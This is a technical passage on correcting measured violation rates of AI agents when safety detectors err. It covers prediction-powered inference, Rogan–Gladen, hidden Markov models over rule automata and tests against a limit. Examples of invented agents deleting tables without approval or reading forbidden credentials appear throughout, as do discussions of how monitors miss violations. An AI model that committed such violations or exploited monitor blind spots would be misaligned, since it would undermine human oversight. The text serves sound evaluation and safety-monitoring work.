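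The exact calculation is different. If reviewers read n random unflagged traces and find no violation, the 95% upper bound on the missed share is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 100 traces it is 2.95%. There are 1,752 unflagged traces, so up to about 52 of them could be missed violations, although in fact only one or so is. They could add 2.6 points to the violation rate, which is more than the whole true rate.

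The evaluator can bound the overall violation rate by combining 97.5% upper bounds for the two groups, which both hold at least 95% of the time. The bound is 24.7% for 16 violations in 100 flagged traces and 3.6% for none in 100 unflagged traces. Weighted by the groups' shares, these bounds add up to 6.2%. That is higher than the 5.0% upper limit from 4 violations in 200 random traces, so an evaluator who mainly needs an upper bound on the violation rate gains nothing from splitting the sample evenly between flagged and unflagged traces.

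Reading more unflagged traces lowers the upper bound on missed violations slowly. It would take about 520 such traces, all clean, to show that misses add less than half a percentage point to the violation rate. Reliable outside knowledge of the detector's sensitivity could also rule out a large number of misses.

Reviewers would find a missed violation in about 7% of evaluations, and finding just one would raise the estimated rate from about 2% to almost 3%.

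### Rogan–Gladen or prediction-powered inference?

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for language-model judges, while Chen and colleagues prefer tuned prediction-powered inference or the weighted estimate. They differ because they assume different things about where the labels come from, not because either group made a mathematical mistake.

Chen and colleagues prove that untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that tuning reduces it further. The proof assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the items under evaluation. Their simulations used 2,000 items, true rates from 10% to 90% and judges with 60% to 80% sensitivity and specificity. Tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than untuned ones. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times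 as wide as the tuned ones.

The methods ranked in the same order on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 per pair of models), the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned and weighted methods and 35 to 44 for the untuned one. For Rogan–Gladen it was 76 to 96 points wide, which leaves almost no information about which model people prefer.

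Rogan–Gladen does badly in this setting because it uses the labels only to estimate s and f. If 4 of 200 random traces are labelled as violations, the estimator does not use that as direct evidence about the violation rate. Chen and colleagues also show that a method can model the detector's error rates and still be as precise as the tuned method. Maximum likelihood does this by finding the values of θ, s and f that best fit all the labels and verdicts together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on s and f, taken from 75% credible intervals around their values in the labelled data. The limits introduce a small bias but reduce the variance. They reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike, and by up to about 30% in a version that handles groups of items separately, with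 the largest gains when there were few labels.

Lee and colleagues consider a different situation, where the evaluator labels a calibration set once and reuses it for new test data with a different true rate. They simulated a true rate of 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set, and kept the judge's error rates the same in both. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased.

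The next table applies this to the running case. The evaluator takes 200 labels from an adversarial test in which 20% of traces contain a violation, and uses them to correct the measured rate of an agent whose true rate is 2%. The detector's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both sets of traces. The last column gives the average result, ignoring random variation.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate (true rate 2%) |
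|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | true violation rate | 20% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | true violation rate and measured rate | 10.3% |
| Weighting by verdict | precision and missed share | 9.4% |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | the detector's average error | 4.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and false positive rate | 2.0% |

Tuning makes the bias worse here because it gives more weight to the labels, which come from the wrong population. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from a set with a different true rate, the formula with λ is unbiased only when λ = 1/(s − f), which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running case, this λ is 1.16, compared with 0.14 for the most precise estimate from random labels. The larger λ makes the estimate more uncertain, but the estimate no longer relies on the labelled set's violation rate.

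Rogan–Gladen requires the detector to have the same error rates in the set being corrected as in the set where those rates were measured. Sets of agent runs with different violation rates usually differ in other ways too. For example, an adversarial test may have longer runs or more obvious violations. Using SpecGuard's error rates on Chinese conversations to correct the 12.4% measured on English ones would give 10.1%, five times the true rate. An error of one percentage point in f moves the estimate by 1.1 points, more than half the true rate in this case.

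Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting the measured rate in each group, and combining the results. An evaluator could do the same with short and long runs, although each group would need enough compliant traces to estimate its false positive rate.

For most agent evaluations, it is better to label a random sample of the traces under evaluation and use the tuned or weighted method. Random sampling guarantees the condition those methods require, while Rogan–Gladen relies on error rates carrying over from another set, which nobody can guarantee. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when new labels are impossible, for example because a developer publishes only a measured rate, or when the calibration set consists of planted violations and clean traces, which the other methods cannot use.

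A randomly drawn sample can still become biased if some of its traces are never labeled. Reviewers may skip very long traces, or access rules may keep them from reading runs with customer data. If violations are more common in those traces, the labeled traces are no longer a random sample.

### How many labels can a detector save?

Since tuned prediction-powered inference barely improved on labels alone in the running case, one might hope for a cleverer formula. For random labels and yes-or-no verdicts there isn't one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using only the labels and verdicts can have a smaller variance than the best-tuned version. They also show that the verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

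1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdict and label. It does not matter how many unlabelled traces the detector reads. In the running case ρ² is 0.13, so 200 labels can do the work of at most 231.

Their main result is that if a judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. For a safety rule, the agent's score is the share of traces that comply. A detector that is right at least half the time therefore meets the condition if it is wrong at least as often as the agent breaks the rule. Here the detector is wrong on 10.5% of traces and the agent violates the rule in 2%, so the limit applies.

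Rare violations are therefore a hard case for any detector, and a detector of fixed quality saves fewer labels as agents become safer. To save more than half of the labels, a detector has to classify more than 98% of traces correctly for an agent with a 2% violation rate, and more than 99.9% for an agent with a 0.1% rate.

High agreement with reviewers does not guarantee that a detector is useful. If 2% of traces contain violations, a detector that flags 2% of traces at random would agree with reviewers on 96% of traces and give the correct violation rate. But its flags would be unrelated to the violations, so it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

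In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on their age, so the savings from a current detector still depend on how often it errs compared with the agent.

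There are two ways around the limit. One is to use a detector that makes far fewer mistakes than the agent, which is realistic when checking the agent's work is easier than doing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes only a fraction ε (epsilon) as many mistakes as the model it judges, the maximum gain from prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε. For example, if an agent breaks a rule in 2% of traces and a coded check is wrong on 0.5% of them, ε is 1/4, so the check could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of eight.

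The other is to label set numbers of flagged and unflagged checks instead of drawing from all checks at random. In the running case, labelling 100 of each gives an estimate with the same variance as about 720 random labels, a gain of 3.6 times, though the warning about missed violations still applies. Forming groups does not always help this much. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the tuned method within groups of inputs. Dorner and colleagues found that for state-of-the-art models, using the judge's scores rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

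Lee and colleagues examined how accurate a judge must be for Rogan–Gladen calibration to be better than using the human labels directly, given a fixed number of labels and unlimited verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a true rate of 50% and, by the same formula, about 98% at a true rate of 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

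### Correcting for an unrepresentative labelled sample

If the labelled traces differ from the rest in known ways, an evaluator can adjust for the differences. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine two adjustments so that the result is valid if either of them is good enough. One is a model that predicts the human label from the features of an item, including a language model's rating. The other is a set of weights that make the labelled items resemble the target population. The estimator is

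average prediction over all target items + weighted average of (label − prediction) over labelled items.

With equal weights, and the detector's verdict as the prediction, this would be untuned prediction-powered inference.

Suppose that 80% of the database agent's traces are short and 1% of those contain a violation, while 20% are long and 6% of those contain one. The true violation rate is 2%. Reviewers avoid long traces, labeling 180 short ones and 20 long ones, so the labels alone give an average estimate of 1.5%.

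- If the evaluator predicts 1% for every trace, which is wrong for long ones, but weights long traces correctly by a factor of two, the average prediction is 1% and the weighted correction adds 1 point. The estimate is 2%.
- If the predictions are right for both kinds of trace but the weights are all equal, the average prediction is 2% and the correction is zero. The estimate is again 2%.
- If both are wrong, with 1% predicted for every trace and equal weights, the correction adds only half a point, and the estimate is 1.5%.

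Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic data set and two built partly from real conversations, with ratings of helpfulness or harm. They varied how much the labelled items differed from the target population and how often raters dropped out. Averaged over these conditions, the 95% intervals from their best version contained the true value in 100%, 93% and 86% of trials on the three data sets. Intervals from tuned prediction-powered inference, which assumes that the labelled items are a random sample, did so in 3%, 0% and 1% of trials. A more flexible variant, which learns the relation between ratings and labels, reached 56%, 66% and 40%.

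Even the best version fell short of 95% on the most realistic data, and none of the tests involved agent runs or an event with a rate as low as 2%. With four violations in 200 labels, a model that predicts violations has very little to learn from. A few violations with large weights could also dominate the estimate.

The method assumes that items with the same recorded features have the same chance of a given label in both populations, which the labelled data cannot confirm. If reviewers skip long traces, the evaluator can correct for length. But weighting by length will not remove the bias if reviewers skip traces that look confusing, and those traces contain more violations than others of the same length. Weighting also cannot account for a kind of trace that reviewers never label. If reviewers can still go back and label a random sample of the skipped traces, the evaluator will usually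 learn more from that sample than from a better model of why those traces were skipped.

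## Can a verdict carry the uncertainty in its labels?

The corrections described so far keep each yes-or-no verdict and adjust the final rate. An evaluator can instead treat the detector's labels as evidence about the true predicates and calculate the probability that each trace breaks the rule. The average of these probabilities estimates the violation rate.

### The credential rule by hand

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's steps really contain a forbidden credential read. The detector has a step sensitivity of 90% and a step false positive rate of 1%, and steps are independent of each other. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a real read at a flagged step and at an unflagged one:

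flagged: (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%

unflagged: (0.001 × 0.10) / (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.99) = 0.01%.

A 50-step trace with one flag is compliant only if the flag is false and the detector missed nothing at the other 49 steps:

probability of a violation = 1 − (1 − 0.083) × (1 − 0.0001)^49 ≈ 8.7%.

The ordinary check would record this trace as a violation. The table gives the results for other numbers of flags.

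| Flagged steps | Share of 50-step traces | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 31.8% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 1.7% | 24% |

The average of the probabilities, weighted by the shares, is 4.9%, which is the true violation rate in this example. The ordinary check would report 42%. The evaluator has to average the probabilities without first rounding each one to 0 or 1. A violation is more likely than not only when a trace has at least eight flags, so counting only the traces above 50% would give a rate of almost zero.

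The result depends heavily on how common forbidden reads are. If they made up 0.01% of steps, a trace with one flag would have a 0.9% chance of being a violation. If they made up 1%, the chance would be 50%. The evaluator can estimate the frequency by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to steps, but this estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. The detector flags 1.089% of all steps in this example. If its false positive rate were 1.089% instead of 1%, an agent that never read a forbidden credential would produce just as many flags.

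### Following hidden predicates through a rule about order

The deletion rule's verdict depends on what came first, so the number of flags is not enough to determine it. A hidden Markov model can account for order. It describes a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces visible signals with fixed probabilities. Here the hidden state is what really happened at a step, and the signal is the detector's label.

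The evaluator also turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For the deletion rule it has three states: waiting (no approval or deletion yet), approved and violated. The calculation then goes through the trace one step at a time:

1. Give the waiting state a weight of one.
2. For each thing that could really have happened at the next step, multiply the weight by its probability under the model of the agent's behaviour.
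3. Multiply by the probability that the detector would then give the label it gave.
4. Move the automaton according to the true event, and add up the weights that end in the same combination of hidden state and automaton state.
5. After the last step, divide the weight of the violated state by the total weight.

In symbols, if w(i, m) is the weight of hidden state i with automaton state m, then

new w(j, n) = P(label | j) × sum of [w(i, m) × P(i → j)],

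where the sum covers every i and every m from which the true event in j moves the automaton to n. This is a version of the forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models. It considers every possible history without listing them, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the trace.

In an invented example, an operator who has not yet approved a deletion does so at 5% of steps. The agent deletes a table at 0.2% of steps before it has approval and at 30% of steps afterward. The detector finds 90% of approvals, falsely reports an approval at 1% of uneventful steps, and makes no mistakes about deletions. In one run, it reports no events at the first three steps and a deletion at the fourth.

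After the first step, the weight of a missed approval is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, and the weight of an uneventful step is 0.948 × 0.99, or 0.939. The table continues the calculation, with the weights divided by their total at each step.

| Step | Detector's label | Waiting | Approved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | none | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 3 | none | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
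| 4 | table deleted | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The ordinary check would return "violated", but the probability of a violation is 35%. An agent with approval is 150 times as likely as one without it to delete a table at any given step, so the deletion is evidence that the detector missed an approval.

The same reasoning can make a bad agent look safer than it is. If the agent really deleted without approval at 2% of steps, the same four labels would mean an 84% chance of a violation. An evaluator using a behaviour model learned from an earlier, careful agent would still calculate 35%. The model requires an estimate of how often the agent breaks the rule, which is what the evaluation is meant to find out.

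### Missing events on a Mars rover and misread stages of disease

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues first combined a hidden Markov model with a rule's automaton in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011). They wanted to monitor software without recording every event, because recording slows the program. Their record may miss events but is never wrong about the ones it contains, so each recorded event moves the automaton directly and the model fills in only the gaps. With an unreliable detector, the hidden events have to move the automaton at every step, as in the example above.

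They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule required every command to succeed eventually, with no failure reported in between. The simulator produced 200 runs averaging 587 events each, and about half of the runs broke the rule. They replaced 47% of the events with gaps. They chose the structure of a six-state model by hand, learned its probabilities from half of the runs and tested it on the other half.

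To measure accuracy, they grouped runs by their calculated probability of satisfying the rule and compared each group's average probability with the share of its runs that actually did. The average gap was 2 percentage points, compared with 31 when they checked the incomplete record as if nothing were missing.

The test favoured the method in some ways. The model was trained on runs of the same simulator, and the team used the complete record to match each gap to the right command. The measure also checks only whether the probabilities match how often runs satisfy the rule, so a method that gave every run a 50% chance would have scored well, because about half of the runs satisfied it. An evaluator can apply the same test to an agent by grouping the validation sample by calculated probability and comparing each group's probabilities with the reviewers' labels.

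*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) extends the approach to rules that no finite automaton can express, such as matching an unlimited number of openings and closings. Its rover example also shows why filling each gap with the most likely event is dangerous. When the rover is acting on its own, 90% of messages from Earth are routine pings and 3% are orders to stop, so a monitor that treated every lost message as a ping would miss every lost order to stop.

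Epidemiologists have a related problem when doctors misjudge the stage of a disease at some visits. In 2003, Jackson and colleagues described a general hidden Markov model that uses such data to estimate both the rates of progression and the probabilities of misclassification. In msmbayes, a current software package for these models, the user supplies a table of which stages a doctor could mistake for which others. One of its examples follows heart transplant recipients through three stages of a disease called CAV.

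The order of labels can reveal errors because some sequences are impossible. If a disease never improves, a record that goes from stage 2 back to stage 1 must contain an error. An agent's trace can contain similar contradictions, such as dropping the same table twice without recreating it in between. An evaluator could also specify in the model that the detector may misread approvals but not commands that code recognises exactly.

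### When the labels do not settle the verdict

A monitor can return "unknown" instead of calculating a probability. A verdict can remain unknown after the run ends because the evidence is ambiguous or missing, whereas "undecided" means that later steps could still settle it. Bollig's definition covers both cases by requiring a monitor to return "satisfied" or "violated" only if that verdict is right for every run compatible with what it has observed.

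Ordinary monitors break this principle by treating a missing predicate as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, give the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear site and must not abandon its mission unless it has detected gamma radiation. If the robot returns to base and the trace contains no radiation reading, an ordinary monitor reports a violation, even though the sensor may have failed. Their method replaces each predicate with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". When neither holds, the monitor can return "unknown".

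For the database agent, the detector could label a message "unclear" when the operator writes "fine by me" and it is uncertain what the message refers to. The polarity rule from earlier then lets the evaluator find the unknown verdicts by checking each trace twice, first counting every unclear message as an approval and then counting none of them. If the two results differ, the trace's verdict is unknown.

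Suppose that, of 1,000 traces, 30 are labeled violations both times, 900 are labeled compliant both times, and 70 change labels. If the evaluator treats those 70 as unknown, like a judge's unresolved cases, the violation rate lies between 3% and 10%. The evaluator can narrow the range by having people read the 70 traces. The range assumes that every definite label is correct, and it does not include the chance variation from testing only 1,000 runs.

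Checking each trace twice can give "unknown" even when the evidence is enough to decide the verdict. Suppose the operator's message approved deleting either the orders table or the customers table, but not both, and the agent deleted both. One deletion must have been unapproved. But the first check counts the message as approval for both tables and finds no violation, while the second counts it as approval for neither and finds a violation, so the verdict is "unknown".

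*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) avoids the problem by keeping each unknown value as a variable. In its example, a processor's load over three consecutive readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that tracks only the range of the running total adds the missing reading's range and later subtracts it, which leaves a total between 12 and 20. A symbolic monitor cancels the missing value and gets exactly 16, which is a violation. The symbolic monitor rules out a verdict only when no possible values of the unknowns would make that verdict true. For yes-or-no predicates, its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace.

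Ferguson and colleagues' theorem showed that a firm limit on the number of wrong labels can make some verdicts certain. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a limit in general terms by considering all traces that differ from the observed one in at most k steps. The verdict is certain if all these traces receive the same one, and unknown otherwise.

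A limit that usually holds is not enough. With k = 1, two reported reads count as proof of a violation. In the 50-step example at the start of this section, 91% of traces stay within that limit, but those that exceed it are mostly traces with several flags. The method would declare 10% of traces certain violations, and only 18% of those would be real.

### Passing confidence scores to the rule

A detector's yes-or-no answer often leaves out information about its confidence. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a survey of runtime verification for autonomous systems, describes a statistical framework that monitors a language model using the model's confidence scores. But systems that check conversations may still discard this information. For example, TemporalGuard, described in *SoK* (2026), turns messages into true-or-false propositions before checking them. The most detailed work on passing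 confidence scores to temporal logic concerns video.

Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, test whether generated videos show events in the order the prompt requested. A vision-language model answers whether each proposition is true in a short group of frames, and the probability it assigns to its answer becomes a confidence score. The system builds a Markov chain from these scores, and a program called Storm calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

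The chain does not model how events follow one another. Its probability of entering a state is the product of the scores for the current frames, whatever came before. The calculation therefore treats both propositions and groups of frames as independent. Under the credential rule, it would reduce to

probability of a violation = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − c_T),

where c_t is the confidence that step t contains a forbidden read. This is the earlier false-alarm formula with scores in place of error rates. A score of 1% at every step of a clean 50-step run would again give 39.5%, so even very low scores need to be accurate.

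Sharan and colleagues calibrated their models on 40,000 pairs of images and captions by finding the confidence threshold that gave the most correct answers. They made the incorrect pairs by matching images with captions at random. Most such captions are probably easy to reject, so the test reveals little about how the models handle near misses, which are the hard cases for a credential detector. One model, Llama 3.2 11B, stayed overconfident after calibration. Scores based on its outputs had correlations with human ratings of −0.02 to 0.16 across the four video generators tested, compared with 0.29 to 0.51 for InternVL2-8B.

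The system's last step converts each video's score to a rank among other videos, so the final score is not a probability. On real videos, the average score was 0.82 with the right caption and 0.30 with a wrong one. If the scores were read as probabilities, averaging them over videos with wrong captions would suggest that 30% of the captions matched, when none did.

Other systems also reshape the probabilities. *NeuS-QA* (2025), which answers questions about long videos, applies a curve that lowers values below a chosen threshold. *FVScore* (2026) replaces the logical operators with simpler arithmetic, so "always" becomes the average confidence over the video and "eventually" becomes the maximum. This may suit a grade for video quality, but it doesn't suit a safety rule, because an agent that certainly reads a forbidden credential at one step in 50 and behaves well at the others still scores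 0.98 for "always compliant".

Good calibration on familiar data may not carry over to new data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. A detector could be similarly overconfident when an agent has new tools or an unfamiliar writing style.

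Scoring every predicate at every step is also slow. Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *RT-NeuS* that it can make video analysis up to 130 times slower than asking a model the question directly. They cut the time by a factor of up to 13, partly by scoring all propositions together and skipping frames that seem irrelevant. The system gives skipped frames a score of zero, so if the filter drops the one frame that matters, the later calculation treats the event as impossible in that frame. For 2,000 agent runs of 50 steps with five predicates, scoring each predicate separately would take 500,000 model calls, and scoring them together would take 100,000.

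### When is the extra modelling worth it?

Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with calculated probabilities can improve precision very little. Suppose reviewers label 200 random traces from the credential example, and the evaluator uses tuned prediction-powered inference. With yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate is at most as precise as one from 212 labels without a detector. With the calculated probabilities, that number rises only to 215, because the number of flags adds little information beyond whether there was any flag.

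Confidence scores can help more. Suppose the detector is highly confident in 80% of its correct flags and 5% of its false ones. Trace probabilities that use this information would make the 200 labels worth about 346. Ignoring all low-confidence flags would make them worth about 343, so it makes sense to try a better threshold before building a model.

Using the order of events can improve verdicts in ways that changing a threshold cannot. In the four-step deletion example, the detector was certain about the deletion and had given no sign of an approval, so changing its threshold might not have helped. Only the behaviour model indicated a possible missed approval. Trace probabilities also help reviewers decide what to read first, especially when traces with the same verdict differ widely in how likely they are to be violations.

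But this approach requires a believable model of the agent. *ProbGuard* (2025) shows that building one can be practical. It groups an agent's states into a few categories, learns from recorded runs how the agent moves between them, and raises an alert when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. However, it was designed to predict danger, and a model used to correct a violation rate must be accurate about rare violations, for which there is the least data. An evaluator comparing two agents would also need a separate model for each.

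The standard hidden Markov model also assumes that the detector's errors are independent from step to step. Under this assumption, three flags on a 50-step trace give a 23% probability of a violation. But if the same dummy key triggers all three, the second and third flags add no evidence, and the probability should stay near the 8.7% for a single flag. More complex models can account for correlated errors, but they require an estimate of how strong the correlation is.

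Validation on whole traces avoids these assumptions, because reviewers compare the final verdict with what the agent did, however the errors arose. An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by calculating a probability for each trace and using it in place of the yes-or-no verdict in tuned prediction-powered inference. If the labelled traces are a random sample, a poor model of the agent makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Without such a sample, errors in the model can bias the estimated violation rate.

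## What can an evaluator claim, and what should the report contain?

Safety claims often set an upper limit on the violation rate. Before releasing the database agent, a developer might want to state that it breaks the deletion rule in fewer than 2% of runs. A corrected rate of 1.5% doesn't establish this if its uncertainty interval extends to 4%. The claim could also still be true when the measured rate is 3%, if most of the flags are false positives.

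### Testing a rate against a limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test for such claims. The test assumes that the true violation rate is at or above the limit, α, and the agent passes only if the data provide strong evidence against this. The evaluator needs the detector's verdicts on many traces and a smaller calibration set that also has human labels.

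The first step converts the limit to the detector's scale. An agent exactly at the limit would have an average measured rate of

α′ = f + (s − f) × α,

where s and f are again the trace sensitivity and the trace false positive rate. The second step lowers this value to allow for chance:

critical value = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × s(1 − s)/v + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/c].

Here N is the number of traces with verdicts, and v and c are the numbers of violating and compliant calibration traces. The agent passes if its measured rate is below the critical value. The three terms under the root come from uncertainty in the measured rate, in s, and in f, so a smaller calibration set makes the test harder to pass.

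The factor 1.645 is meant to keep the risk of passing an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit to 5%. Feng and colleagues prove that this risk is at most 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. The proof doesn't give the size of that term, so the guarantee holds reliably only for large samples. They note that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits for such cases.

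### A worked case with a limit of 2%

Suppose an evaluator has a detector's verdicts on 10,000 traces and calibrates the detector on 500 compliant traces and 50 planted violations. The table compares two such detectors, both with 80% sensitivity.

| | False positive rate 6% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% limit on the detector's scale | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Typical critical value | 5.7% | 1.5% |
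| Average measured rate if the agent never breaks the rule | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that this agent passes | about 40% | nearly 100% |
| Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% passes | about 15% | about 85% |

With the first detector, an agent that never breaks the rule will fail more often than it passes, almost entirely because the false positive rate is uncertain. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the critical value would be 7.0%. That agent would then nearly always pass, and the agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass about nine times in ten.

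Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. They prove that, with many verdicts, a test that uses estimated error rates is always less likely to pass a safe model than one that uses known error rates. More labels narrow the gap, but slowly. The evaluator would need about 2,000 compliant calibration traces to give the perfect agent an 80% chance of passing with the first detector.

Outside knowledge can also narrow it. When Feng and colleagues restricted the estimates of s and f to a range assumed in advance, fewer safe models failed the test, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test may pass unsafe models more often than intended.

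### When are human labels alone better?

Reviewers could instead read 550 random traces without a detector and pass the agent if they find at most five violations. An agent with a true violation rate at the 2% limit would then pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 53% of the time. The second detector does better than this review, but the first does much worse.

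The second detector's advantage depends on the planted violations being as hard to detect as real ones. If the calibration traces were a random sample from the agent with a 1% rate, only five or six of the 550 would contain violations. For random calibration samples and many verdicts, Feng and colleagues prove that the detector-based test is more likely to pass a safe agent than human labels alone only if

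(s − f)² > [α² × s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

This condition is demanding when the limit is 2% and the true rate θ is 1%. A detector that catches every violation needs a false positive rate below about 1%, and one with no false positives needs a sensitivity above about 80%. With SpecGuard's error rates on English conversations, the right side of the condition is about 13 times the left.

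The experiments used much easier limits. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the test kept wrongful passes near 5%, but it outperformed human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. The team found the same pattern with small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and with answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more safe models than the new test, but none matched the version with known error rates. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result.

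They also describe a case in which the test passed a model that misclassified 41% of items, although the limit was 30%. The calibration set had only 25 items. The model had classified 17 of them correctly, but the judge wrongly flagged 9 of those 17, so the estimated false positive rate was 53%. That raised the converted limit to 67% and the critical value to about 46%. The judge flagged 45% of all items, which was below the critical value, so the model passed.

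The estimated false positive rate of 53% was almost certainly too high, because a judge that is better than chance must have a false positive rate below the share of items it flags, which was 45% here. Overestimating the false positive rate makes the test more lenient, because the evaluator then dismisses real violations as false alarms. As shown earlier, reviewers who overlook violations also inflate this estimate.

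Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge and calibrating it on the same labels. An evaluator who tries several detectors and keeps the one that looks best should measure its error rates on traces not used to choose it.

### What zero flagged traces show

Suppose the detector flags none of 1,000 traces. The expected share of flagged traces is then at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Since real violations alone contribute s × θ to that share,

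true violation rate ≤ 0.3% / s.

If the detector flags nothing and is known to catch 80% of violations, the true rate is at most about 0.4%. If it catches only 10%, the bound is 3%. If its sensitivity is unknown, the result gives no bound, because a detector that received empty files would also flag nothing. The result does show that false alarms are rare on this agent's compliant traces, provided most of its traces are compliant.

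A rough estimate of sensitivity is enough for many claims. To conclude that the true violation rate is below 2%, the evaluator only needs to know that the detector catches at least 15% of violations. If the detector found all three of three planted violations, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.3%, allowing for uncertainty in both the sensitivity and the measured rate. If it found 16 of 20, the bound would be about 0.7%. Both calculations assume that the planted violations resemble the real ones.

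A result of zero violations is simpler to interpret when it comes from human labels. If reviewers read 149 random traces and correctly find no violation, the rate is below 2% at 95% confidence, regardless of the detector's errors. But a fairly safe agent will often fail this test, since an agent with a true rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of producing 149 clean traces.

### What to do without a validation sample

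An evaluator who has a measured rate but no reference labels can use quantitative bias analysis, a method epidemiologists use to calculate how a result would change under different assumptions about the errors. Lash, Fox and colleagues consider it essential when a report recommends action and plausible errors could change the decision (*Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, 2014).

In one of their examples, pooled studies suggested that strong electromagnetic fields at home raised the risk of childhood leukaemia by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A bias analysis found that the data were also compatible with no effect.

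The simplest method is to choose a plausible range for each error rate and correct the measured violation rate using several values from each range. Suppose the measured rate is 3%, and the evaluator believes that sensitivity is at least 70% and the false positive rate is at most 3%. The table shows the true rates these assumptions allow.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
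|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4.3%, before allowing for chance variation in the traces. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so an evaluator who can do only a little checking should use it to find out how often the flags are false.

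The ranges may come from tests on similar traces, including a developer's published accuracy figures for its monitor, or from experts. Lash and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident, and recommend that analysts also read the evidence themselves and justify the values they choose.

In a probabilistic analysis, the evaluator assigns a probability distribution to each error rate, draws values many times and corrects the measured violation rate with each draw. Unlike a range, a distribution can treat extreme values as less likely than central ones. Suppose the false positive rate is most likely 1% and becomes steadily less likely towards 0% and 3%, while sensitivity is most likely between 80% and 90% and becomes less likely towards 70% and 100%. The median corrected rate is then 2.1%, and 95% of the corrected rates fall between 0.5% and 3.3%. Slightly under half are below 2%,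 so the analysis does not support a claim that the agent meets a 2% limit.

Some draws may produce impossible results. If the measured rate were 1%, two thirds of these draws would give a negative violation rate. Lash and colleagues see little harm in discarding a small proportion of impossible draws if the analyst reports how many. A large proportion suggests that the assumptions conflict with the data. In the 1% example, the assumptions would probably overstate the detector's false positive rate on this agent.

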